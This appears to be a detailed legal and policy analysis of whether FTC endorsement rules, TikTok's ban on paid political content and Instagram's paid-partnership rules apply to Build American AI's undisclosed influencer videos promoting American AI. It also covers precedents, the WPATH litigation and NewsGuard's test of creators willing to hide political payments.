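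Build American AI could not pass that duty to SM4. According to FTC staff, a company that hires an outside firm to run its influencer programme remains responsible and should ask for regular reports on compliance. SM4 could also be liable, because it recruited creators and gave them talking points, and the Guides cover agencies that hire and direct endorsers who then fail to make necessary disclosures. The FTC does not treat companies that only provide production services, such as filming or editing the videos, as intermediaries of this kind.

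Linke and Madson could be liable too, since each posted her own endorsement. But FTC staff usually concentrate on advertisers and their agencies, and consider action against an individual mainly when she has ignored warnings. They also say one rogue influencer is unlikely to prompt a case if the company reasonably trains and monitors its influencers.

The missing instructions to creators would matter most in assigning blame. If Build American AI or SM4 told creators to name the group and checked their posts, two omissions would look like lapses that the organisers should have corrected. If the brief asked only for "#ad", or told creators to leave the client out, the organisers would bear most of the blame. FTC staff advise companies that approve influencers' posts in advance to check the disclosures at the same time, so evidence that SM4 had reviewed the videos before they went up would make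 it hard for the agency to blame the creators.

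## Do the FTC's rules reach a paid message about AI policy?

The FTC's rules probably do not cover a video that only argues for American leadership in AI or only warns about China, because that is political speech, which the agency does not regulate. Megan Linke's video is harder to classify because she praised AI as a household tool and also made a political point. No court appears to have ruled on a paid post like hers, and the closest precedents concern industries defending products that people could buy.

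The FTC's authority over advertising covers only commercial speech, meaning speech that promotes a product or a transaction. US courts let the government regulate such speech more than political speech. The FTC Act also does not cover genuine nonprofits, and Build American AI is a nonprofit. The FTC would have to overcome both limits to act against the group, but it would only have to show that the videos were commercial speech to act against SM4 or a creator.

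### The arguments for and against coverage

The argument against coverage rests on the FTC's own statements about its jurisdiction. In their published answers on the Endorsement Guides, FTC staff write that the agency "doesn't have jurisdiction over political advertisements". In the 2023 notice that adopted the current Guides, the FTC told a commenter who wanted an outright ban on buying fake followers that its jurisdiction "is limited to commercial speech", so it could not reach someone who bought them out of vanity. If Build American AI's videos are political advertisements and not commercial speech, the FTC cannot require them to carry an ad label or name a sponsor.

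The premise about the agency's powers is sound. Regulators rarely understate their own authority, and The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Political campaigns are quietly paying influencers to support candidates* (2026) also reports that the FTC makes an exception for political messaging. It is less certain that these videos are political advertisements, a term the one-sentence staff answer does not define. An ad for a candidate plainly counts, but Build American AI paid for issue advocacy, which argues for a position on public policy without urging a vote for or against anyone. Staff may well have meant to include that too. But if a political theme were always enough, a company could avoid the rules by adding a patriotic slogan to an ordinary sales pitch.

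The argument for coverage starts from the Guides' definition of "product", which includes "any product, service, brand, company, or industry". Linke and Uche Madson were paid to praise the American AI industry, and Leading the Future's largest donors stand to gain if that industry grows. On this view, the videos are advertising because they are paid promotion of a product on behalf of people with a financial stake in it.

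The definition gives this argument limited support. The 2023 revision proposed adding only "brand" to it, and the only concern the FTC reported about that change was how review platforms should sort reviews, not industry campaigns. More importantly, the Guides interpret Section 5 of the FTC Act and cannot extend it. The definition specifies what an endorsement can be about, but an endorsement must also be an advertising, marketing or promotional message. FTC staff add that a message is an endorsement only if it comes from a marketer or someone acting for one.

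A dairy association that pays a creator to say "drink more milk" easily meets that condition, because its members sell milk. Build American AI meets it only if a group that campaigns for AI companies' preferred laws counts as a marketer. The word "industry" would therefore help the FTC once a court had decided the videos were commercial speech, but it is little reason for a court to decide that they are.

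The funders' financial interests do not settle the question either. A steelmaker that buys an ad supporting tariffs expects to profit from them, but most people would still call the ad political.

### How courts tell commercial speech from political speech

The classification matters because the government may ban commercial speech that misleads, while political speech keeps most of its First Amendment protection even when it is false. Under the narrowest definition, commercial speech is speech that only proposes a transaction, such as "I will sell you this drug at this price".

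Payment alone does not make a message commercial. In New York Times v. Sullivan (1964), the Supreme Court considered a full-page newspaper ad in which supporters of the civil rights movement described abuses in the South and asked for donations. Although the newspaper had charged for the space, the Court refused to treat the ad as commercial speech because it expressed opinions and grievances on matters of the highest public concern. By the same reasoning, a fee from SM4 would not make a creator's political statement commercial.

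Bolger v. Youngs Drug Products (1983) is the key precedent in most later disputes about mixed messages. Youngs, which sold Trojan condoms, wanted to mail material to households that had not asked for it, but a federal law banned mailing unsolicited ads for contraceptives. Some of the material was ordinary sales flyers, but two pamphlets were harder to classify. One described several Trojan products as part of a discussion of condoms and sexuality. The other was mostly about venereal disease and identified Youngs only at the bottom of the last page, as the company that had contributed the pamphlet as a public service.

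The Court treated both pamphlets as commercial speech because of three factors in combination:

- Youngs conceded that the pamphlets were advertisements.
- They referred to a product.
- Youngs had an economic motive for mailing them.

The Court said that no single factor would have been enough to make the message commercial, but that a message need not have all three. It also held that a company cannot gain the full protection of political speech just by linking its product to a public debate. Youngs still won, because commercial speech has some protection and the ban went too far.

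Linke's and Madson's videos appear to fit the first factor because both women labelled their posts as ads. But "ad" on Instagram may just mean that someone paid for the post, and the civil rights supporters' appeal was an ad in that sense too.

The second factor supports the FTC's case less strongly but does not rule it out. Neither woman is known to have named an AI product. In a footnote, the *Bolger* Court accepted that a message can be commercial even if it names no brand. A company that dominates a market can promote the product in general and expect to make many of the resulting sales, and a trade association can promote it for its members' benefit. If OpenAI had paid for Linke's video, the reasoning about dominant companies might apply, but OpenAI denies having funded Build American AI.

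That leaves the economic motive, which is hard to prove without knowing who paid. If AI companies supplied most of the nonprofit's money, the videos would look more like the work of a trade association. If the money came from investors with wide holdings, or from people who simply want the United States to stay ahead of China, the link to any sale would be weaker. The donor secrecy critics complain about therefore also makes it harder to show that the FTC has authority.

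### What the courts and the FTC made of eggs and cigarettes

The best precedent for applying the FTC's rules to such a message is National Commission on Egg Nutrition v. FTC, which a federal appeals court decided in 1977. People in the egg industry set up the egg commission after warnings about cholesterol began to hurt sales. It told readers in newspaper ads there was no scientific evidence that eating eggs increased the risk of heart disease. The FTC found this deceptive because such evidence existed, although scientists disagreed about how to interpret it.

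The egg commission replied that it was taking part in a debate about public health, but the court held that the ads were commercial speech. The court did not limit that category to explicit offers of sale, and included false claims about a product's safety that a seller makes to persuade people to buy it. The importance of the scientific debate did not protect a false statement about the state of the evidence.

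But the court thought part of the FTC's order went too far. The FTC wanted the commission, whenever it discussed the evidence, to add that many experts believed dietary cholesterol might increase the risk of heart disease. The court thought this would force the commission to argue its opponents' case. Instead, it required the commission to say that experts disagreed and that it was presenting its own side. Such a statement is fairly close to what Linke's and Madson's posts lacked, since it would have told readers they were hearing from an interested party.

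The FTC went further in its R.J. Reynolds decision of 1988. In 1985 the tobacco company had published an ad headed "Of cigarettes and science", which looked like an opinion column and promoted no brand. It described a large government-funded trial in which one group of men received help to reduce their risk of heart disease, including help to stop smoking. Reynolds pointed out that this group did not have significantly fewer heart disease deaths than the comparison group, and concluded that the controversy over smoking and health remained open. The FTC's complaint alleged that Reynolds had misrepresented the trial, which was not designed to test whether smoking causes heart disease. Men in the trial who stopped smoking had done better than those who continued.

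An administrative law judge at the FTC dismissed the complaint, ruling that the ad was an editorial with full constitutional protection. The commissioners reversed him. They reasoned that a cigarette company's paid message about the health effects of smoking could be commercial speech even without a brand name or a price, because it discussed an attribute of the product that mattered to buyers and could help maintain demand by reassuring smokers. They decided only that the judge had dismissed the case too early, and sent it back for evidence. Reynolds later settled, promising not to misrepresent the medical trial, and no court reviewed the commissioners' reasoning.

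Both cases give the FTC only limited support. The egg ruling binds only the courts of one federal circuit. The Reynolds decision shows how the agency read its own powers in 1988, and it might not read them so broadly now that its staff disclaim authority over political advertisements. Both cases also involved a false claim about a product's effect on the body. The complaint about Linke and Madson concerns what they left out, and nobody has shown that anything they said about AI was false.

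### Why aspartame is a closer fit than national investment

The dietitians in the FTC's 2023 warning letters defended an ingredient in drinks that the sponsor's members sell, so someone who believed them could go and buy a diet soda. A follower who believed Madson's claim about investment and jobs had nothing in particular to buy, but she might think better of AI or one day support a politician who opposes state AI laws. The funders would benefit from that mostly through legislation and public opinion, rather than through her purchases.

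This difference affects what the FTC would have to prove. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement on deception, an omission is material if it is likely to affect a consumer's choice or conduct regarding a product. In the 2023 notice, the FTC accepted that it must prove that a connection is material and cannot shift that burden to the marketer. For aspartame, the agency could ask shoppers whether they would have trusted the advice less if they had known the soft drinks industry was paying. For Madson's video, it could show that followers would have trusted her less, but it would struggle to identify any purchase this affected.

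The type of claim matters too. The safety of a sweetener at a given dose is a question about a product, and regulators can gather evidence on it. The claim that national investment in AI will create jobs is an economic forecast of the kind voters and politicians often debate. A court would be reluctant to let the FTC supervise that debate merely because one side paid a lifestyle creator to join it.

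An AI industry group could still run a campaign much like the one for aspartame. If an association of chatbot companies paid Linke to say that chatbots are safe for children, she would be making a claim about a product its members sell, and a parent might sign up for an account because of it. The egg ruling would apply almost directly, even if the safety of chatbots were also politically contested.

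### The posts and the script, line by line

Linke's video and Build American AI's sample lines contain several kinds of statement. No court has classified these lines, so the classifications below are judgements about how a court might see each one.

| Line | From | Likely reading | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps her stay organised | Linke's video | Mostly commercial | Recommends a type of product for its usefulness, without naming a brand |
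| "it's important we keep building it here in the US" | Linke's video | Mostly political | Concerns where the country should develop a technology |
| Investing in American AI will bring innovation and jobs | Madson's video | Mixed, but closer to political | Praises an industry for benefits to the country rather than to a customer |
| China is trying hard to overtake the United States in AI | Sample script | Political | Describes a rivalry between countries |
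| China could get her and her children's personal data | Sample script | Mixed | Could put viewers off Chinese apps, but names none |
| China could take American jobs | Sample script | Political | Makes a claim about the national economy |
| "In the AI innovation race, I’m Team USA!!!" | Sample script | Mostly political | Declares support for a country, and only indirectly for its companies |

Linke's remark about staying organised is the FTC's strongest evidence that the video was commercial. If she had shown a named chatbot planning her week, and its maker had paid her, the remark would clearly be commercial. But she named no brand, so the FTC would have to argue that Build American AI was promoting AI on behalf of companies that sell it. The group's other advertising suggests a political purpose, because it asked people to sign up as supporters and to back a federal law. The group seems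 to have wanted the household tip mainly to introduce its political message.

Whether Madson's line is commercial depends on what she meant by "investing". An invitation to buy shares in AI companies would be commercial, and securities law might also apply. She more likely meant that the country should put money and effort into AI, which is a view about policy.

The worry about children's data is the part of the China script closest to consumer advice. A mother who heard it might replace a Chinese app with an American one, and American AI companies would gain a customer. But the speaker warns about what China might do if it overtakes the United States, and doesn't describe how any particular app handles data. The other suggested themes, which include national security according to IBTimes UK, have less to do with consumer choices.

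Naming a product would not automatically make a post commercial. In the campaigns Model Republic investigated, influencers promoted an article titled "Trump's latest move to ensure American AI dominance", about sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. The issue was whether the government should allow the exports, and hardly anyone who follows a political influencer on X buys data centre chips. If Nvidia had paid for the posts, which is not established, the company's motive would strengthen the case for calling them commercial, but they would still be mainly about government policy.

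A court would consider each video as a whole, and the Supreme Court has ruled both ways on messages that mix commercial and other speech. In Riley v. National Federation of the Blind (1988), it gave full protection to charitable appeals because any commercial element was "inextricably intertwined" with protected speech. A year later, in Board of Trustees v. Fox, it considered parties where a company's representatives sold housewares and also talked about running a home. The Court treated the sales pitch as commercial speech because the representatives could have sold housewares without the talk or given the talk without selling anything.

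Linke's video resembles the housewares parties in *Fox* in one respect, because she could have recommended AI for family schedules without mentioning the United States. A court that followed *Fox* might let the FTC regulate that recommendation. But the housewares company wanted to make sales, while Linke's sponsor sold nothing and was paying for the part about policy. The FTC would have a reasonable argument about Linke's video, a weak one about Madson's, and almost no argument about a video in which the creator simply read out the China script.

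### Can the FTC act against a nonprofit?

Even if the videos were commercial speech, Build American AI could argue that the FTC Act does not apply to it. The Act covers people, partnerships and corporations, and it counts a nonprofit as a corporation only if the group carries on business "for its own profit or that of its members". That definition covers most trade associations but not genuine charities. In 1975, in an earlier round of the egg commission dispute, the appeals court held that the FTC could act against the commission, a nonprofit, because it existed to increase the egg industry's profits.

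The Supreme Court interpreted the same words in California Dental Association v. FTC (1999). The FTC had objected to how the association, a nonprofit to which about three-quarters of California's dentists belonged, restricted its members' advertising of prices and quality. The association argued that the Act did not cover it, but the justices unanimously disagreed. The association gave its members access to insurance and financing on good terms, and it lobbied, litigated and ran marketing and public relations campaigns in their interests. The Court did not require that any minimum share of a group's work be for its members' profit, as long as the economic benefit to them was substantial rather than trivial or merely presumed. The FTC won on jurisdiction but lost on whether the restrictions were unlawful.

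The ruling partly fits Build American AI. The dentists' association also lobbied and ran public relations campaigns, and a federal law overriding state AI rules could save AI companies a lot of money. Nathan Leamer's remark about corporate funders having a say makes the group sound like a trade association.

But the dentists' association provided services to its members, and Build American AI may have no members in that sense. Its 500,000 "grassroots" supporters are names on a mailing list and do not share in any profit. The FTC would have to persuade a court to treat the donors as members and then show a substantial benefit to them in particular, although a law that overrode state rules would help every AI company, including those that gave nothing. Build American AI's tax status is also less helpful to the FTC. The dentists' association was exempt under section 501(c)(6), the category for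 business leagues, while Build American AI is a 501(c)(4), the category for social welfare groups. Tax status is evidence but not decisive, because courts look at how a group actually operates.

A current dispute shows how the FTC argues such cases. In January 2026, the FTC demanded documents from the World Professional Association for Transgender Health (WPATH), a nonprofit that publishes guidelines on treatment for transgender people. WPATH responded in February with its *Petition to Quash the United States Federal Trade Commission's Civil Investigative Demand* (2026). In *Order Denying Petition to Quash Civil Investigative Demand*, FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson (2026) rejected WPATH's objection that the agency has no power over nonprofits. He distinguished the power to investigate from the power to enforce, and wrote that the FTC may demand documents from any legal entity, partly to find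 out whether the entity is a genuine nonprofit.

Ferguson explained that the agency decides this by considering a group's primary purpose and how much of its money or other benefits goes to related companies or individuals. It also considers whether those companies or individuals have used the group "as a device to seek monetary gain". The benefits need not be profits in the usual sense.

Under those criteria, the FTC would have reasonable grounds to ask Build American AI who its funders are and what they expected to gain. The answers could reveal, at least to the agency, who supplied most of the group's $50 million. The group could refuse to answer unless a court ordered it to comply.

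In June the FTC and four states sued WPATH in Texas. The FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2026) alleges that WPATH works for its members' profit by promoting treatments that they sell to families, and that it drafted its guidelines so that insurers would pay for those treatments. In its announcement, the FTC (2026) described WPATH as "an association of clinicians who profit from pediatric medical transition services". WPATH denies that the agency has any authority over it or its "noncommercial speech", according to Fierce Healthcare's *FTC, states sue transgender health association over 'misleading' gender care guidance* (2026).

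These are allegations, but they show the kind of link the FTC thinks it needs. The agency alleges that WPATH has professional members who sell a service, and that patients buy it because of what WPATH publishes. For Build American AI, the FTC could currently show only that people with interests in AI fund a wider network and that the nonprofit's campaign might help their businesses. Even if the courts accept the agency's case against WPATH, a case against Build American AI would be much harder to make.

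### SM4 and the creators

The limit on nonprofits would not protect SM4 or the creators. SM4 is presumably run for profit, and the Act covers individuals such as Linke and Madson. The FTC could bring a case against SM4 or any of the creators if the videos were commercial speech, even if a court ruled that Build American AI was a genuine nonprofit.

The FTC has used a similar approach with charities. Ferguson cited an earlier decision on commercial fundraisers who made calls for an organisation. Under that decision, the FTC could demand documents from the organisation, whether or not it could sue the organisation, because the documents might help it investigate the fundraisers. By the same logic, the FTC could ask Build American AI for its contract with SM4 and its instructions to creators.

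FTC staff also assume that a creator still has duties when the sponsor is an association. Their published Q&A includes a question from someone hired by a trade association as an "ambassador" to promote its conference on social media. Staff tell the ambassador to disclose the relationship, including in posts written outside paid hours. But a conference is something people attend and often pay for, so the example does not show that staff would give the same advice about a post on national AI policy.

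SM4 sells marketing services and the creators sell access to their audiences, but that does not make every message they carry commercial. The newspaper in the *Sullivan* case was also a business selling advertising space. An FTC case against SM4 would therefore have the same weakness as one against its client, because both would depend on whether viewers were being sold anything.

### Has the FTC acted?

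No FTC complaint, investigation or statement about Build American AI's campaign appears to have become public between the Wired report in May 2026 and early December. This is weak evidence of how the agency views its powers, because the FTC usually keeps investigations confidential and may have had no interest in the campaign, regardless of whether it thought it had jurisdiction.

The WPATH dispute gives the FTC another reason to be cautious with advocacy groups. On 7 May a federal judge, James Boasberg, paused the FTC's investigations of WPATH and another medical association, the Endocrine Society. He found both groups likely to show that the FTC was retaliating against them for protected speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *Judge Pauses FTC Probe into Transgender Health Provider Groups* (2026). The agency withdrew its demand to WPATH and then filed the Texas suit, which covers many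 of the same statements.

In July Boasberg declined to halt that suit. He saw it as separate from the document demand and was unwilling to stop a case in another court without a compelling reason, according to Tushnet (2026), *DDC won’t protect World Professional Association for Transgender Health against FTC/WD Tex*. Rebecca Tushnet, a law professor who writes about advertising and free speech, considers the suit an attempt to suppress speech, though she thinks Boasberg's ruling would be right in ordinary times. By her account, the ruling did not settle whether WPATH works for its members' profit.

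Build American AI could make a similar retaliation complaint if the FTC demanded its donor records after a political dispute. It would need evidence that the agency was punishing it for its views, and a routine inquiry into missing sponsor names would provide little such evidence.

The FTC's past cases against influencers involved things for sale. Its first complaint against individual influencers, in 2017, concerned two video game personalities who had not properly disclosed their ties to a service they promoted. Citeline's *FTC Takes First Enforcement Action Against Social Media Influencers* reported that the agency sent warning letters to 21 others at the same time. The Teami case involved tea. The 2023 letters to dietitians went somewhat further, since some of the posts defended sugary foods in general without promoting a brand, but those foods were still for sale in any supermarket.

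## What do TikTok and Instagram require of paid political posts?

TikTok bans paid political posts, even if the creator discloses the payment. Instagram allows many of them but requires the creator to tag the sponsor by name. Megan Linke and Uche Madson labelled their Instagram videos as ads without naming a sponsor, so they probably broke Instagram's rules, whatever the law required. SM4's later offer of $5,000 for a TikTok video was riskier for creators, because TikTok bans any paid video that argues for Build American AI's policies.

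These rules are conditions for using a private service. TikTok and Instagram can remove a post or restrict an account, but they can't fine anyone. The limits that weaken the FTC's position don't apply to them, because a private company can restrict political speech on its own platform without proving that the speaker was selling something.

### TikTok's ban on paid politics

The most detailed version of the ban is in TikTok's *Politics, Governments, and Elections*, an advertising policy last updated in October 2025. The ban covers ordinary ads, payments to creators for "branded political content", and Promote, a tool that lets users pay TikTok to show their posts to more people. TikTok still allows political opinions that nobody has paid for, even if the same words would break the rule in a paid post.

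TikTok's Community Guidelines, which apply to every user, also prohibit "paid political advertising, whether or not it's disclosed", according to the copy attached to TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026), which the company filed with the state's attorney general on 1 April. A creator therefore can't make a banned video acceptable by adding "#ad" or naming Build American AI. TikTok can remove the video and give the account a strike, and an account with enough strikes can lose access permanently. If TikTok only suspects that a political post is a paid ad, it can keep the post out of the For You feed, the stream of recommended videos that brings creators new viewers.

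The October 2025 policy defines political content to include ads that refer to, promote or oppose candidates, current officials, parties or political action committees. It also includes advocacy for or against "legislative, judicial, or executive outcomes, processes, or policy proposals", which TikTok says covers ads about government policies and political systems. Issue advocacy counts if it takes a side on a law or policy, even if it mentions no candidate, so a paid video asking Congress to override state AI laws would clearly be political.

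The policy is less clear about a video that takes a general position on a public issue without mentioning any law or policy. Earlier versions seemed to cover such videos more directly. The ban TikTok first announced in 2019 included "advocacy ads, or issue ads", according to IBTimes UK's *TikTok bans streaming of political ads*. The branded content policy TikTok published in November 2023 prohibited "all political or issue-based advertising", though its definition mostly covered candidates, elections and legislation. TikTok's *Politics, Religion, and Culture*, the July 2024 version of its ad rules, extended the ban to "non-political advertisers expressing political views". The October 2025 version does not repeat either phrase. TikTok probably didn't intend the omission to allow paid issue campaigns, since the market rules in its *Branded Content Policy*, dated November 2025, still refer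 to a "global prohibition on political content". But a creator could reasonably argue that a video that mentions no law or policy falls outside the current definition.

TikTok no longer lists an exception for cause-based ads. In 2021 it allowed them from nonprofits and government agencies if they were "not driven by partisan political motives", according to Mozilla (2021), the nonprofit behind the Firefox browser. The current policy makes exceptions only for official election authorities and for government bodies, which can advertise on approved subjects such as public health or tourism. Build American AI's nonprofit status would not qualify it for an exception.

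TikTok also bars political action committees, and anyone acting on their behalf, from advertising on any subject. If SM4 did answer to Josh Vlasto of the super PAC Leading the Future, TikTok could reject the whole campaign without deciding whether any of the videos were political.

TikTok prohibits paid content that refers to a political action committee. Read literally, that rule would prohibit a creator from disclosing in a paid video that her sponsor is tied to the super PAC Leading the Future.

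The change in ownership of TikTok's US business does not appear to have altered the ban. TikTok USDS Joint Venture took over the US platform on 22 January 2026 and issued new terms of service the same day, which still require users to follow the Community Guidelines and the branded content policy. In its April filing, the company told California that the guidelines had not changed since the previous report. *TikTok outlines US election preparations* (Hutchinson, 2026) summarises the company's plans for the midterms, including a dedicated election control centre and closer monitoring of coordinated influence operations and misleading AI-generated content, but does not mention paid creators.

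### TikTok's commercial content label

TikTok separately requires creators to turn on a disclosure setting whenever they post content that promotes a brand, product or service. In instructions dated January 2026, TikTok tells creators paid by someone else to select "Branded content", which adds the words "Paid partnership" to the post. They can also tag the partner, but *About the content disclosure setting for creators* presents the tag mainly as a way for partners to see how a video performs and use it in ads. The label therefore shows viewers that someone paid for a video, but not necessarily who.

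TikTok's 2023 branded content policy requires creators to make clear what product or service they are promoting, without sending viewers to a profile page or link. This rule is little help when the sponsor wants to promote a view about China. Build American AI could argue that a video with no brand, product or service doesn't need the label. The ban on paid political advertising would still apply, whether or not the creator turned on the disclosure setting.

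TikTok looks for unlabelled ads by checking for signs such as promo codes, tagged brands, logos and product demonstrations. When it finds one, it notifies the creator, who has 24 hours to add the label or appeal before TikTok removes the video from the For You feed. Build American AI's sample lines contain none of those signs. If a mother says she is worried about China while making dinner, her video looks much like an unpaid user's opinion, so TikTok's checks would probably miss that she was paid.

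### Instagram's paid partnership label

Instagram's rule for paid posts is closer to what the campaign's critics wanted. Instagram tells creators, in undated instructions, that they must "use the paid partnership label to tag the brand". Its business site says that viewers of a tagged post then see "Paid partnership with" and the partner's name. Writing "#ad" in a caption does not satisfy the rule, nor does using the label without tagging anyone. Linke and Madson therefore did not meet this requirement, however they labelled their posts.

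Instagram has applied its branded content requirement to political messages before, although its business site describes branded content as a post that a company pays for to promote its "business, product, or service". The influencers could object that their videos don't fit that description, since Linke promoted American AI rather than Build American AI. But in 2020 Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign paid popular meme accounts to post about him, and Tubefilter (2020) reported that Facebook, which owned Instagram and is now called Meta, decided to allow posts sponsored by US campaigns as long as the creators used the branded content tool. Facebook said a note or hashtag in the caption was not enough, and asked the Bloomberg accounts to add the tag to posts they had already published.

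Instagram's current rules, set out on another undated page, bar candidates, elected and appointed officials, parties, registered political committees and government agencies from running branded content. They also bar messages that the law regulates as political advertising. In the United States, however, creators can use the branded content tool if the paying partner has Meta's authorisation to run ads about social issues, elections or politics. It is unclear whether this exception also applies to political committees.

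Build American AI appears to be eligible as a sponsor because it is a nonprofit and not a registered committee. Its videos may not count as regulated political advertising, in which case the group wouldn't need the exception. If it did, it probably had the necessary authorisation, because it had already run Meta ads seeking support for a federal AI law. Leading the Future, a registered committee, would have had more trouble sponsoring the same posts in its own name.

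Instagram therefore gave Build American AI a way to pay for these videos openly. Adding the tag would have taken the creators a few taps, although it might also have made the videos less persuasive.

### Stricter rules for boosted posts

Instagram requires more if someone pays to boost a post, because the post then becomes an ad. Meta's *Ads about Social Issues, Elections or Politics*, whose current text includes a provision that took effect on 1 June 2026, sets the rules for ads on public issues. The advertiser must complete an authorisation process before running such an ad and add a verified "Paid for by" line that shows who is responsible.

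The public can search these ads in Meta's Ad Library. If Meta notices that a running ad lacks the "Paid for by" line, it stops the ad and still adds it to the library. Instagram users can also report political or social-issue ads that have no disclaimer. An ordinary paid post, however, reaches a creator's followers without ad review and does not need a "Paid for by" line, no matter how many people see it.

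The paid partnership label and the "Paid for by" line are separate requirements. According to Meta's *Boost Existing Instagram Media as Partnership Ads*, a technical guide updated in April 2026, advertisers can boost posts that don't have the paid partnership label. Build American AI could therefore have boosted Linke's video without the label. If Meta considered the video to be about a social issue, the group would still have had to put its name on the ad.

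Meta applies these rules to "any social issue" and explains what counts on a separate help page. Its US list has long had headings for the economy and for security and foreign policy, but none for AI. Meta has generally applied the rules to ads that contain discussion, debate or advocacy on a listed subject, so an ad that only mentions AI, such as one for a chatbot that plans family meals, normally wouldn't need a "Paid for by" line.

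Build American AI's message about China would probably count. The sample lines describe a contest between two countries, which fits security and foreign policy, and a threat to American jobs, which fits the economy. Madson's claim that investing in American AI will bring jobs also fits the economy, although a reviewer could mistake it for general praise of an industry. Linke's video is the hardest to place because it is about getting organised and includes only a short remark about where the country should build AI.

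Meta also requires authorisation and a "Paid for by" line for any ad made by or on behalf of a political action committee. If Leading the Future was directing the campaign, any boosted video would have needed both, however mild its message.

Nobody has reported that Build American AI boosted Linke's or Madson's post. If it didn't, Meta's strictest rules did not apply to either post. That would have helped the group, because creators with large followings could spread its message without each video appearing in the Ad Library.

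### What compliant posts would have looked like

To comply, Linke's Instagram post would have had to show "Paid partnership with" and Build American AI's account name, which her followers could have tapped to learn more about the group. FTC staff might still have wanted a clearer disclosure in the video itself, given their doubts about platform labels. A boosted version would probably also have needed "Paid for by Build American AI." Reporters could then have searched for the group's name to find other boosted videos.

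The table applies both platforms' rules to four possible videos and assumes that Build American AI, rather than the super PAC, is the real sponsor. Neither company has ruled on any of the four videos.

| Video | TikTok | Ordinary Instagram post | Boosted Instagram post |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI helps a family stay organised | Probably allowed | Allowed if the sponsor is tagged | Probably no "Paid for by" line needed |
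| The same tip, plus a remark that the US should keep building AI | Uncertain | Allowed if the sponsor is tagged | "Paid for by" line probably needed |
| The sample lines about beating China | Probably banned | Allowed if the sponsor is tagged | "Paid for by" line needed |
| A request to support a federal law overriding state AI rules | Banned | Allowed if the sponsor is tagged | "Paid for by" line needed |

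To comply with TikTok's rules, the creator would have to leave out most of what Build American AI wanted her to say. She could probably recommend AI for household tasks under a "Paid partnership" label. TikTok might also allow her to add a general remark about American leadership, because she would not be supporting any particular policy.

It is less clear that the China script counts as paid political advertising. It names no law, and its call to support "Team USA" could pass for ordinary patriotism. A moderator who knew that Build American AI was campaigning for a federal AI law would have good reason to treat the script as a paid political ad, though one who saw only the video might not.

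### When disclosure gets a post removed

TikTok's ban on paid political posts gives creators a reason to hide payments. Creators usually agree terms with sponsors off the platform, so TikTok can't see the payments and has to rely heavily on what creators disclose. A creator who discloses a political payment gives TikTok the evidence it needs to remove her post. Linzer, Tzanis and Woolley write in *Mapping the Political Influencer Industry and the Problems it Causes for Democracy* (2026) that creators can get around such rules simply by not disclosing the partnership.

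Creators have less incentive to leave ordinary ads unlabelled. TikTok tells them that labelling a post does not reduce its reach, based on an internal study of nearly 2 million videos from 2023. This is little help to a creator with a political sponsor, because TikTok bans paid political posts, labelled or not.

In August 2026, The New York Times published an investigation into creators whom political campaigns had paid. Reporters found three TikTok posts supporting Katie Porter's campaign for governor of California that had no disclosure, although the campaign had paid the creators. In seven other cases, they found the disclosure only after opening a hidden section for comments that TikTok had flagged as potentially offensive or disturbing.

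Sander Jennings, a Florida influencer who received $22,000, said he and the campaign had agreed to put the disclosure in the comments to get around TikTok's practice of removing paid political posts. He did not know how it had ended up in the hidden section of the comments. California law required a disclosure, but displaying it prominently could have led TikTok to remove the post. Porter said her campaign had reviewed the posts and complied with the law.

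Jennings's explanation for putting the disclosure in the comments is credible because it makes him look evasive, so he had little reason to invent it. It doesn't show that the other creators had the same motive, or that anyone meant the comments to be hidden, since TikTok's automatic filters may have hidden them. But few viewers look for an ad label in the comments, even when the comments are visible.

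In June 2026 a marketing agency offered Kendall Boyle, a TikTok creator in Michigan, money for videos about rising living costs. The client was Majority Forward, a dark money group linked to a Democratic super PAC, in an arrangement similar to Build American AI's. The agency told Boyle that "the paid partnership label will not be included in any posts" and that she would not mention Majority Forward. Majority Forward later said that this language explained what FEC rules required and that it had fully followed them. Complying with election law would not have made the videos acceptable under TikTok's own rules.

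### NewsGuard's test

NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested how readily creators would hide a political payment. In October 2026 it invented a consultancy, R&H Strategies, and emailed 60 US political influencers. It offered each $750 to $2,000 for a one-minute TikTok video supporting a congressional candidate whose politics matched theirs. The email asked for content that felt "organic" and added, "we ask that you not disclose that the video is paid content".

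Twenty-one influencers said they were interested and did not object to the condition, according to Tech Times UK's *Twenty-one TikTok Influencers Showed Interest in Offers to Hide Political Ad Payments* (2026). Five declined and two asked about the condition. Most of the other 32 presumably never replied. Influencers with 50,000 to 150,000 followers were the most likely to show interest.

NewsGuard then held 12 phone calls with interested influencers or their representatives. Nine confirmed that the influencer would post the message without disclosing the payment. Three of the nine were talent managers, and one manager later denied that these early discussions amounted to accepting a deal. NewsGuard did not commission any videos or pay anyone, and it revealed the deception after the calls.

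The headline of NewsGuard's *Pay to Say* (2026), that 35% of the influencers "agree" to promote candidates without disclosure, is stronger than these results, because 35% is the share who replied with interest. Political Wire's *Political Influencers Caught in Sting* (2026) quotes more careful passages, which say that the 21 "were interested in the deal". Nine of the 60 (15%) gave explicit confirmation. The true figure could be higher, since NewsGuard did not speak to everyone who was interested, or lower, since some who agreed on the phone might have backed out before posting.

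Even 15% is enough for a sponsor who needs only a few creators. But NewsGuard's results don't show that TikTok's ban made creators willing. To test that, NewsGuard would have needed to compare the replies with those to a similar offer for a platform that allows paid political posts, or to an offer that let influencers disclose the payment. It also approached people who already posted about politics and asked them to support candidates. Lifestyle creators might be more cautious about politics, or they might know less about the rules and see an offer about American AI as an ordinary sponsorship.

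At least one influencer knew the offer was improper. Heather Overstreet, a conservative creator in Missouri with 73,200 followers, asked the supposed consultants whether they knew they were "technically not allowed to do that". She later posted a recording of the call on TikTok.

### An older problem

Mozilla had found similar weaknesses in TikTok's enforcement five years earlier. In February 2021, its researchers examined the data TikTok attached to individual posts. The data identified campaigns bought through TikTok's own advertising system as ads, but not influencers' posts tagged "#ad" or "#sponsored". Mozilla concluded that TikTok was relying on creators to disclose their own deals and would find paid partnerships harder to monitor.

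The researchers also looked for creators with ties to political groups. On the right, they found people connected to Turning Point USA, a conservative nonprofit, who posted political messages without explaining any financial relationship. On the left, they pointed to The 99 Problems, a political committee that had funded creators supporting Joe Biden. This evidence was weaker than the data on ad labels. Some examples involved free trips to conferences, which Mozilla counted as payment but which did not show that anyone had bought a particular post. Turning Point USA said it ran very few official paid partnerships.

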